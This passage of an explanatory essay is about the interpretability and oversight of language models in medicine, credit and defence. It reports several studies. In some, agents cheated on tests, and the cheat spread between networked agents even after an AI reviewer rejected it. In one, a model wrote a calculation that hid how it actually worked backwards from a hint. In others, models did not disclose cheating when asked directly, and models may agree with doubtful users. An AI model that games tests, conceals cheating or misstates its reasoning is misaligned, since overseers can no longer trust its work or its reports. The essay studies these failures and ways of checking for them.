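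Vaid's results raise a concern about systems such as MAI-DxO, in which several agents share their work. A cheat could spread even after an AI reviewer had rejected it, and 34% of agents cheated in that case. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. An authority that approved each agent separately would miss this, because agents that rarely cheat alone may cheat often in a group. Nobody has shown the same pattern in diagnosis, where the agents would have no visible tests to pass.

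### Looking inside the model

Researchers can try to check a model's written reasoning against the network's internal activity. They look for patterns that respond to recognisable things, such as a number or a place, and trace how these patterns affect one another and the output. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that was given a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4, and wrote out what looked like an ordinary calculation. The internal analysis showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and written an intermediate value of 0.8 because that value led to 4.

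Probes like those in the Sokoban research offer another check. Young cites studies that test whether a network's activity can show that an answer is right or wrong when its written reasoning does not. If such probes prove reliable, they could flag suspect answers without anyone having to understand the whole network.

Researchers can also edit some of the facts a model has stored, which would be useful when a legislature repeals a statute or an alliance changes. The Federation of American Scientists notes in a memo that such edits can damage performance elsewhere, and that better interpretability might reduce these side effects. The memo also quotes a 2025 industry projection that it could take another five to ten years to understand models' internals reliably. Until then, agencies will find it hard to apply the memo's advice to prefer interpretable systems to language models, because, as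 the Federation acknowledges, there is no agreed way to rank models by how interpretable they are.

### A policy that answers questions

The AI Clinician's whole policy fits in a table of 750 rows. One of the models Young tested has 685 billion parameters, which would take more than 21,000 years to read at one per second. Its states can't be listed either, since any text is a state. A language model is therefore the worst candidate in any of the three sectors if the policy has to be readable.

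A doctor can, however, ask a language model questions that no dosing network could answer, such as which finding is the strongest evidence against this diagnosis, or whether it took the patient's kidney disease into account. In the sepsis experiments, doctors made little use of fixed lists of influential inputs. A conversation might help them more, because they can ask about whatever concerns them, and the reply may remind them of something they can check in the chart.

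Follow-up questions are risky to rely on because the reply comes from the same policy and the same training. If people rewarded answers they found agreeable, a doctor who sounds doubtful may get a reply that agrees. In the British cyber tests, most of the models did not disclose cheating when someone asked them directly.

Testing a language model is often safer than asking it to explain its answer. A hospital that wants to know whether the senior doctor's guess affected the answer can delete the guess from the notes and run the case again, several times if the answers vary. A credit agency can similarly change one fact about a customer. This method works less well for a series of actions, such as those of an agent that orders medical tests over several days.

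External limits work on a language model's actions as they do on a small network's. A shield can cap the vasopressor dose, and a defence agency can deny an agent access to a system whatever reasons the agent gives. A sentencing memorandum or a diagnosis cannot be capped like a dose, so the safeguard there is a person with the time and knowledge to check what the model wrote.
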